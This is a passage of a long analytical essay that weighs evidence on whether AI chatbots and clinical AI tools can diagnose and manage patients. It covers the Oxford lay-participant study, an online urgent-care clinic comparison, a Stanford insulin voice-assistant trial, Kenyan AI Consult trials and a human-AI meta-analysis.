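According to *Medical chatbots* (2026), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, the participants in the Oxford study were pretending to be patients. If so, the study is also a simulation, and Whyte's counterexample is open to his own objection.

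### Ten scenarios and two questions

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that begin at home, including gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until all three agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and the researchers combined the lists into an answer key. The scenarios were new, so the LLMs could not have memorised them.

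Each scenario describes a person for the participant to play. One is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The description also covers his engineering degree and medical history. Bean and colleagues included details unrelated to the illness so that participants would have to work out what mattered.

They recruited 1,298 adults in Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, between August and October 2024, and paid them £2.25 each. Chance decided who went into each of four groups, which the researchers balanced so that each resembled the adult population:

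- 340 people used OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- 343 used Meta's Llama 3.
- 314 used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers.
- 301 formed the control group and could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service.

Participants completed up to two scenarios each, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. Participants given an LLM had to consult it at least once per scenario but could talk to it for as long as they liked. They did not know which model they were using.

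Everyone then chose among five options for seeking care: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice, and this answer counted as correct if at least one of the conditions was on the doctors' list. Software did the matching, so Whyte's worry about graders who know which answers came from a machine does not apply.

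### What the models and the people scored

The researchers also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times, with the same two questions. The table compares those results with the models' responses when a participant described the case.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
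| Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using an LLM named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5 per cent of the time, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if the LLM users succeeded a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47 per cent of the time. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions on the doctors' list.

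The four groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek care. Participants chose the right level of care in 43 per cent of all responses, and they tended to underestimate how serious the problem was whether or not they had an LLM. The lack of a measurable difference limits how much harm the study can show, because going to the right place matters more for someone ill at home than knowing the name of the disease.

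The gap between the LLMs' 95 per cent and the participants' 34.5 per cent is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the scoring did not penalise wrong guesses. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. An LLM asked for every relevant condition probably named more, which gave it more chances to be right.

The models' own scores on where to seek care have received less attention, but they are also a problem for the essay. Given all the facts, the three models chose the right level of care only 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and participants' poor descriptions can't explain those errors. But no doctors took the same test. The three doctors who set the answers discussed and rewrote the scenarios until they all agreed, so their agreement doesn't show how often a doctor reading a scenario for the first time would be right.

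Bean and colleagues, and their university, described the results more strongly in public than in the journal. On their laboratory's website, the researchers write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with a web search or their own judgement. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the University of Oxford blames the chatbots' inaccurate and inconsistent information. Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the study, gave a fairer account in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, saying that AI has the knowledge "but people struggle to get useful advice from it".

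### Where the right answer got lost

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. When they had to rely on a participant's description, they named one about 69 per cent of the time. Fewer than 35 per cent of the participants' final answers included one, so the larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In the other nine, the missing information never came up.

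One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three can point to gallstones, and a doctor would normally ask about them.

In the paper's most striking example, two participants given the student's case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, since the messages were very similar. But only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, the classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o was right to treat that message as more alarming. Its mistake was to recommend rest to the first participant without asking how the headache had begun. The other symptoms alone could have meant meningitis.

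The models also made errors that had little to do with missing facts. In two conversations, the model responded mainly to a single term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. In two others, it gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another, it recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

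Participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models offered 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so they picked only slightly better than chance. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. Participants could sometimes correct a model's mistakes, though. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant pointed out the error and reached the right answer.

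### Relaying somebody else's headache

Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study". In the reply that Wachter published, they object that the participants were relaying another person's case. They write that the patient in the scenario had the worst headache of his life, but the participant told the AI about a "bad headache". They argue that someone who really had that headache would have called it the worst ever and repeated this when the AI asked.

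The two headache conversations in the paper do not fit this account, since both participants described the headache as terrible. Participants had roughly 180 conversations with LLMs about that scenario, so others may well have toned the headache down. But in the published example, the participant left out when and how the pain started, and a real patient could do the same.

The objection still has some merit. The participants felt no pain and could not answer a question that the scenario did not cover. They also had little to gain from a careful answer, whereas a frightened patient has good reason to keep typing. But the scenario gave them every important symptom in plain words, while a real patient has to notice and remember the symptoms. Bean and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out the stress of a possible emergency, which might make people describe their symptoms better or worse.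 Using scripts could therefore have biased the result in either direction.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also say that other research directly contradicts the Oxford findings. Their first example is the trial in which specialists preferred AMIE's history-taking to that of doctors. But the patients in that trial also followed scripts, so if scripts make the Oxford result worthless, they weaken the AMIE result too.

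The two results are also compatible. Google had trained AMIE to interview patients, while the Oxford participants used general-purpose models. AMIE's actors had medical training, so they would have known why it mattered when a headache began. And AMIE submitted its own diagnosis, whereas the Oxford participants had to choose one from the conversation. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap. The other study that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite, of 461 visits to a virtual clinic, is more relevant because its patients were real.

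The JAMA essay could have made a better argument. The larger drop in accuracy in the Oxford study came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, when a lay person had to pick from its suggestions. An autonomous system would make the diagnosis itself and could book the scan or appointment. The Oxford figure of 34.5 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how autonomous AI would do, though the earlier fall from 95 to 69 per cent remains a problem for it. Patients would also still have to act on the system's decision, and some would stay at home when it told them to go to hospital.

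They conclude that lay people "should not stand between patients and AI for diagnosis". But parents speak for small children, and many people speak for a relative with dementia. An AI that replaced doctors in primary care would have to get the facts from these parents and relatives, and the conversations in the Oxford study resemble that situation quite closely.

### Knowing which facts matter

Wachter had used the study to support his point that patients usually do not know which facts matter, so doctors have to ask many questions to draw them out. The headache and gallstones conversations support the first part of his point. Both participants left out details they had just read, apparently because they did not realise those details mattered, and being ill does not teach anyone which details matter.

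Bean and colleagues did not test whether a doctor has to ask the questions, because they had no group of participants who described their symptoms to a doctor and no LLM built to take a medical history. Their results show that three general-purpose models from 2024 often failed to make up for what people left out. Doctors might have failed with some of these participants too. In The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026), a doctor named Schwamm makes the stronger claim that a chatbot "has no way to extract that information itself". This is not true of all chatbots, since AMIE extracted such information from actors.

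Wachter does not go that far. In his introduction to the reply, he writes that he expects AI to learn eventually to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, a task many doctors had assumed would remain human. So he now disagrees with the essay mainly about how much else doctors contribute and whether patients will keep valuing it. On gathering facts, he disagrees with it at most about when AI will be good enough.

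*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own story and a case ready for diagnosis the "preformulation gap". Most tests of medical AI start with cases that are ready for diagnosis. The paper argues that developers who cite scores on these tests to justify offering medical consultations are claiming an ability that the tests never measured.

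### Simulated patients as a substitute

Bean and colleagues checked whether software could play the patient realistically, which would let researchers cheaply test how well each new model questions patients. They had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it the same scenarios, and let it consult each of the three models.

These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the human participants. A larger problem was that their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Simulated and human scores were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing where to seek care. When choosing where to seek care, the simulated patients were always right or always wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, while human answers varied much more.

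Exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people would do with the models. The models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on multiple-choice questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20 per cent in the study.

This is some of the best evidence for Whyte's general complaint about simulations, although the study itself used pretend patients. It also makes Google's tests of AMIE with simulated personalities less reassuring, because an LLM playing a worried patient may still describe symptoms in a more orderly way than a worried person would.

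### Newer models and newer tests

All three models in the Oxford study came out in the first half of 2024, before reasoning models. OpenAI's current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is several generations newer than GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they think it's unclear whether people who use them will do better.

There is some reason to think they will. In Microsoft's simulation, where the player has to ask for nearly every fact, the reasoning model o3 did far better than GPT-4o. A model that asks better questions should recover some of what patients leave out, and one that gives a single clear recommendation should leave patients with fewer options to choose between. But Microsoft's Gatekeeper never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question, so the improvement with real people could be much smaller.

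Tests since then have given mixed results. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 vignettes written by clinicians, varying the circumstances to produce 960 responses. The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it underestimated the urgency in 52 per cent of the emergency cases, and advised some patients who were close to respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. Because clinicians had supplied the facts, this failure is more like the Oxford models' poor choices about where to seek care than the participants' omissions. The vignettes deliberately included difficult extremes, so the 52 per cent does not measure how often the product misleads its users.

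Psychiatry provides the clearest evidence against the claim that AI is already better at gathering information. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 LLMs with eight experts and 14 trainees in a virtual psychiatric hospital. On objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored on average 27 percentage points higher than the strongest specialised medical model, and the experts 37 points higher. The experts also scored higher on professionalism in interviews, with 4.25 against 3.72 for the best LLMs. The best LLMs, though, scored higher on expressing empathy, diagnostic rigour and choosing treatment. Google had left psychiatric cases out of AMIE's trial, so both results may be right, but they do not support a single verdict for all of medicine. Because the hospital was virtual, the study may also have the problem that Bean and colleagues found with simulated patients.

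The most favourable newer evidence is AMIE's test with real patients at the Boston clinic. Nobody selected the facts for AMIE, and it listed the final diagnosis for 90 per cent of the patients. In the Oxford study, the model mentioned a relevant condition in only 69 per cent of conversations, although AMIE could list more possibilities and the clinic had excluded emergencies. The Boston result suggests that a system designed to interview patients can get enough information from many of them without a doctor's help.

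But many people use ordinary chatbots rather than systems like AMIE. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about their health at least once a month. Repeating the Oxford study with current models and an added group who type their symptoms to a doctor would test both Wachter's claim and Emanuel's among these users. This need not be expensive, since payments to the original 1,298 participants came to about £2,900.

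## Three studies with real patients

The people in the Oxford study were only pretending to be ill. Three other studies involved real patients, though none had an LLM treating them on its own. In an American online clinic, doctors rated an AI's treatment plans higher than those of the doctors who saw the patients, but nobody checked how the patients fared. In a small trial at Stanford, a voice assistant lowered patients' blood sugar by following a dosing rule that a clinician had chosen. In the Kenyan trial, an LLM improved clinicians' notes but did not clearly reduce treatment failures.

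### An AI and doctors at an online urgent care clinic

Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely on the online clinic study to argue that AI can get the facts from real patients. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) examined 461 visits in June and July 2024 to an online clinic run by the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai and the technology company K Health.

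A patient at this clinic first types the problem into an app. The AI asks about 25 questions in five minutes, combines the answers with the patient's medical record, and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. K Health built the AI from older kinds of machine learning rather than an LLM, trained it on the records of a large online clinic, and added rules based on medical guidelines.

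If the AI calculates a middling chance that the patient needs an emergency department, it only suggests that the doctor consider one. This happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, about a fifth, and the researchers left those visits out. A clinic that ran on this AI alone would still need somebody to handle them. The researchers had already limited the study to respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental complaints, because earlier work had found the AI accurate on them. The 461 visits are therefore ones where it could be expected to do well.

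Four doctors with at least ten years' experience graded the decisions. Two of them read each case, including the patient's answers to the AI and a transcript of the video visit, and a third joined if their grades were far apart. The AI and the treating doctor had agreed on everything in 262 visits, so the researchers had only 85 of those graded and gave them extra weight. They had all 199 other visits graded.

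The table gives the results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The method for calculating these intervals gives a range that contains the true figure in about 95 of every 100 studies.

| Grade | AI | Treating doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% (72.7 to 80.9) | 67.1% (62.9 to 71.1) |
| Reasonable | 9.1% (6.6 to 12.4) | 12.1% (9.3 to 15.7) |
| Inadequate | 11.1% (8.5 to 14.3) | 16.1% (13.2 to 19.4) |
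| Potentially harmful | 2.8% (1.4 to 5.2) | 4.6% (2.9 to 7.3) |

The AI got the higher grade in 20.8 per cent of visits and the doctor in 11.3 per cent. They tied in the rest. Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of visits but account for roughly two-thirds of the AI's net lead. The AI did better in 41 per cent of those visits and the doctor in 9 per cent. On respiratory complaints, which made up most of the sample, the AI did better in 16 per cent of visits and the doctor in 12 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

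The doctors lost marks mainly for treating patients without ordering the right test, such as a urine culture for someone with repeated infections, and for departing from guidelines, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a virus. They also failed to refer some patients for an in-person visit. The AI sent some young, healthy people with Covid to emergency departments unnecessarily, and it missed things a doctor could see on the video, such as thrush in the mouth. The doctors also coped better than the AI when a patient's story changed between the chat and the call.

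The graders knew which plan was the AI's, because the two came in different formats. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract the data and grade the cases. Academics at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation, but Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic. The grading also involved a good deal of judgement. In more than half of the visits where the AI and the doctor differed, the first two graders disagreed enough to need a third.

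This kind of bias is less likely to explain the urinary result, because a doctor either ordered the culture or did not. But the grading scale rewarded following guidelines, and K Health had built guidelines into the AI. Judging treatment by guidelines is reasonable, though it measures the process of care rather than patients' outcomes. Zeltzer and colleagues had no follow-up data, so they could not tell whether patients whose doctors skipped a test were worse off.

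### Whether the doctors had read the AI's advice

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also use this study to argue against hybrid care. In the reply published by Wachter, they write that the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's "even though physicians had access to the AI's recommendations". The doctors could see the AI's advice only by scrolling down the screen, and nobody knows how often they did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, calls this its "major uncertainty" in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care*.

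The study is good evidence that doctors make an AI's decisions worse if most of them read the advice and rejected it. If most never scrolled down to see it, the study compared the AI with doctors who were deciding for themselves, and is not evidence about whether reviewing an AI's advice does harm. The doctors and the AI agreed in 57 per cent of visits, but that doesn't show whether the doctors read the advice, since a competent doctor and a competent AI will often choose the same treatment for a sore throat independently.

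Because the doctors may have missed the AI's advice, Zeltzer and colleagues think the study probably underestimates how much the AI could improve doctors' decisions if the clinic displayed the advice better. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of Emanuel and Baker-Butler's.

The study is stronger evidence on gathering information. The AI planned treatment from what patients had typed and what was in their records, before any doctor had spoken to them. Graders who could also read the later conversation with the doctor still rated 77 per cent of its plans optimal. So for common complaints, software can get enough facts from many real patients, as Emanuel and Baker-Butler say. The study also includes some patients of the kind Wachter was worried about, who told the doctor something different from what they had told the AI.

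### Insulin doses from a smart speaker

The 2023 insulin trial measured something closer to patients' health. People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin usually begin with a low dose and raise it until their blood sugar reaches a target. But the dose often changes only at clinic visits, three to six months apart, so many patients keep taking too little.

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, tested a voice assistant for adjusting insulin doses at four Stanford clinics. They gave 16 patients an Amazon smart speaker. Each day it asked for their blood sugar before breakfast and how much insulin they had taken, and told them what dose to take next. Another 16 patients had their clinicians adjust the dose as usual. These patients also got a speaker, but it only reminded them to fill in a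 log. Each patient took part for eight weeks.

The usual-care patients' median time to the right dose, more than 56 days against 15 with the assistant, is open-ended because fewer than half of them reached it before the trial ended. The effect on blood sugar was also large:

| After eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with blood sugar under control | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 56 percentage points (21 to 91) |
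| Average change in fasting blood sugar | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL | 69 mg/dL (31 to 107) |

Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The numbers of mild episodes were similar, with 11 in the assistant group and ten in the other.

The trial had only 32 patients, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but even the low end of each interval would be a worthwhile improvement. The patients knew which group they were in and reported most of the readings themselves. Nayak and colleagues point out that blood sugar rose in the usual-care group, which may have exaggerated the benefit. Blood sugar is also a stand-in for the outcomes patients care about. High levels damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and an eight-week trial cannot show whether the assistant prevents that.

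According to Medical Economics, the essay cites the trial to support its claim that LLMs manage chronic disease better than doctors. But the assistant did not use an LLM to choose doses. Its software was "rules based and deterministic", so the same readings always produced the same dose. Such a rule might add two units of insulin if three mornings' readings average above the target, and cut the dose after a low one. The rules came from two American societies of endocrinologists, and each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the target and the instructions for changing the dose. The assistant used AI for the conversation, which ran on Amazon's Alexa. Nayak and colleagues write that the technology was "not designed to let the AI independently decide the dose titration", or step-by-step adjustment.

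The usual-care patients did badly largely because nobody was adjusting their insulin between visits, so the trial also doesn't show that clinicians choose worse doses. The assistant changed each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, while clinicians in the usual-care group changed it 1.6 times. Patients in both groups saw a clinician for their diabetes about 1.3 times. A nurse who phoned every morning and applied the same rule might have done just as well, but at much greater cost.

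Another trial is consistent with this explanation. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a test of an AI that learned to personalise insulin doses for adults with type 1 diabetes. The comparison group used a simple dose calculator that did not learn. The AI did not improve blood sugar control among the 33 people analysed, who accepted 79 per cent of its suggested doses and 94 per cent of the simple calculator's. The trial was small and type 1 diabetes is a different disease, but the more advanced way of choosing doses made no visible difference when both groups had help whenever they needed it.

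Both sides of the dispute can cite the Stanford trial. It supports the essay's view that a doctor doesn't need to approve every decision, since the assistant changed doses for weeks without anyone reviewing each change. It also fits Whyte's demand for a care plan "governed by a physician", because clinicians set the limits, could see the readings, and changed the plan for four of the 16 patients.

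The design also weakens Emanuel's explanation for the shortage of real-world evidence. The Stanford researchers had a clinician approve the limits in advance, which let them run their trial without new rules on liability or payment. Researchers could test an LLM within similar limits, at least for decisions as narrow as an insulin dose.

### An LLM checking notes in Kenya

The Kenyan trial did use an LLM, and it measured whether patients got better. Penda Health, which runs the clinics in and around Nairobi, had built the tool, AI Consult, into its electronic records. Each time a clinical officer finished a section of the notes, such as the examination or the diagnosis, the LLM read the notes so far and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concerns, yellow offered advice the officer could open, and red warned of a serious problem.

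In an example from WNYC, a clinical officer named Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, and thought he had a cold. The LLM flagged the fast heart rate in the notes, with a yellow box advising her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a murmur, and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Researchers telephoned the patients three and 14 days after each visit. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient had come back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Two Kenyan family doctors from a panel of six judged each reported event. The doctors on the panel, the patients and the telephone interviewers did not know who had been in the AI group, but the officers did, because they could see the tool on their screens.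 The trial therefore had real patients and a good deal of blinding, both of which Whyte found lacking in the essay's evidence.

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the odds of a better grade were higher with the AI by:

- 74 per cent for the diagnosis (confidence interval 28 to 136 per cent).
- 71 per cent for the treatment plan (25 to 134 per cent).
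- 68 per cent for the completeness of the notes (24 to 127 per cent).

These results are too strong to be chance. But when the researchers counted particular decisions instead of grading the notes, they found little change. Officers with the AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, or to recognise malnutrition in small children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. Fuller notes may also have made the same decisions look better to the panel.

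One small financial benefit was that patients in the AI group each spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics, after adjustment. Running the LLM cost about four cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The officers often followed the LLM's advice only in part or not at all, which affects what the trial can show about AI. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought their choice was justified in just 28 per cent.

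### What the null result can rule out

The trial did not establish a difference in treatment failure between the two groups, so its main result is called null. Failures were slightly more common with the AI in the raw count, but less common after adjustment.

The reversal probably happened because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients but only 9 per cent of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group. An invented example shows how this could hide a benefit. Suppose 4 per cent of treatments normally fail at a clinic with sicker patients and 1 per cent fail at another clinic, and the AI cuts both rates by a quarter. If 70 per cent of the AI group but only 30 per cent of the control group attend the first clinic, the overall failure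 rate is 2.3 per cent in the AI group and 1.9 per cent in the control group.

The adjusted comparison, which allows for differences between clinics and officers, deserves more weight than the raw count because it was the trial's main analysis. It found a gap of 23 per cent. If the AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance in about 13 of every 100 such trials.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 per cent to 1. A reduction that large is unlikely because it lies just outside the confidence interval, though a second analysis put it right at the edge. A large increase is also unlikely. A reduction of a quarter would fit the result well, but by a rough calculation the trial would have needed more than four times as many patients to have a good chance of confirming it.

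The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Running the LLM costs four cents a patient, or about $40 per 1,000 patients, so if the best estimate is right, each failure prevented costs about $8. Even a modest benefit could therefore be well worth the cost.

The trial provides much less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients with the AI and 17 without it died or went into hospital, and reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. But the confidence interval runs from 70 per cent lower odds with the AI to 94 per cent higher. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WNYC that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That figure probably refers to deaths and hospital stays, since the published paper says detecting modest differences in such events would take more than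 100,000.

Ranji is right that better records did not bring a proven improvement in patients' health, but even good advice was likely to have only a small effect in these clinics, which would be hard to prove. Most of the patients had infections, fewer than 2 per cent were over 55, and about 98 per cent did well without the AI. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback. Two weeks is too short to see the benefit of, say, treating high blood pressure. An older population with more chronic disease, or clinics with worse care to begin with, might gain more.

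### The same tool a few months earlier

An earlier study of the tool seems more favourable. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, analysed 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics between January and April 2025, while the company was introducing AI Consult. They describe it as a quality-improvement study, but Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to get the tool, so the study was not purely observational.

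A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the AI, graded a sample of the records. During the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it (confidence interval 7 to 24 per cent) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18 per cent). OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The company was less involved in the later trial, which the Gates Foundation paid for. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

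| | Earlier study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Records graded by doctors | 5,666 | 2,000 |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and individual scores after the first month | None added |
| Patients with a known outcome | About 39% | About 99% |
| Outcome | Not feeling better after eight days | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Rate with the AI | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Rate without it | 4.3% | 2.0% |

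The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found better records with the AI, and neither found a statistically significant difference in how patients fared. In the earlier study, clinicians with the AI had slightly fewer patients who did not feel better, but chance could explain the gap. Three in five patients had no recorded answer, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory. The later trial mainly adds a much better measurement of outcomes.

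The earlier study also shows that the tool's benefit depends heavily on getting clinicians to use it. In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left serious (red) alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians without it, for whom the software recorded alerts but did not display them. Penda then explained the tool's value, coached people individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. The trial added no such encouragement, which may have made the tool less effective.

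Clinicians also learned from the tool. By the end of the earlier study, fewer of their visits triggered a red alert in the first place. The trial began four days after that study ended, so if some clinicians in its control group had been using the tool until then, they may have kept applying what they had learned. That would have made the trial's two groups more alike and the AI's benefit harder to see.

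Two patients in the earlier study died after the software produced red alerts for closer attention. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool and so could not see the alerts. The clinician who treated the other patient, an infant with a fever and low oxygen, had the tool, but it is unclear whether they saw the alerts. Reviewers thought that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths. Two cases cannot show how many lives the tool would save, and reviewers who know that a patient died may find a warning more convincing than it would have seemed at the time.

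Korom and colleagues also found a problem with judging care by what patients do afterwards. Only 8 per cent of patients who had received inappropriate medicines looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12 per cent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients presumably wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got it. A tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore leave patients less satisfied and more likely to go to another clinic, even if it did their health no harm. The trial's panel of doctors partly guarded against this by judging whether each event was a treatment failure, but patients who came back with unresolved symptoms still counted.

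### AI alone and patients' health

Clinical officers made every decision in both Kenyan studies, so neither tested AI alone. No randomised trial published in 2026 appears to have compared patient outcomes under autonomous AI with those under doctors.

The closest is a Chinese trial of PreA, an LLM chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients at two hospitals to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist, and analysed results for 2,069 of them. PreA took the patient's history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. It worked about as well without staff as with them, which gives some support to the idea that ordinary patients can use a medical chatbot by themselves. Nearly half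 of the patients were retired or had no job, and 15 per cent had no more than a primary school education.

Patients who used PreA alone spent 3.1 minutes with the specialist, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it. They also found communication easier. The specialists rated PreA's reports as far more useful than the usual referral, but the usual referral contained only the patient's age and sex. The hospital saved specialists' time partly by having patients spend 3.5 minutes with the chatbot first, which increased the patients' total consultation time.

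The trial measured process and experience, not whether patients got the right diagnosis sooner or recovered faster. Basu (2026) points this out in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, though he calls the trial one of the more rigorous of its kind. He wants larger trials of clinical outcomes and safety before anyone deploys such systems widely on their own. A specialist still saw every patient in this trial, so even a clear improvement in health would have been evidence for hybrid care.

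## Whether a doctor's review makes AI care worse

A specialist saw every patient in the Chinese chatbot trial. The JAMA essay argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, keeping a doctor in the loop like this to correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted in Medical Economics. Experiments support a weaker claim, that people who review the advice of a better AI usually end up less accurate than the AI alone. The size of the loss depends on how they work with the AI, and in some recent trials with doctors it was too small to detect.

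### What 106 experiments found

The essay's main evidence for this premise is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found 5,126 papers. They kept only experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together did a task. That left 106 experiments from 74 papers, with 370 results. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. In others, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds.

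Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, a standard measure of the size of an effect:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

They also corrected for a bias that arises in small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.5 means people with AI scored 5 points below the baseline. The table gives g for two baselines, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

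| Experiments | People with AI, against whichever was better alone | People with AI, against people alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| People better than AI | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | Same comparison |
| AI better than people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |

The essay relies on the −0.54, which means that where the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. But in the same experiments, adding the AI improved the person's performance by even more. A hospital that could run the AI alone would therefore lose accuracy by adding a doctor, but giving the AI to doctors who now work without it would improve their accuracy.

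Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from one group of researchers. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. In identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. To reach 90 per cent, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but did not test this.

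In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This is close to what the AMA wants, so the meta-analysis is relevant to hybrid care. However, many of the participants were students or people paid to take part online. The results also varied widely between experiments, and chance accounts for only about 2 per cent of that variation. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular clinic.

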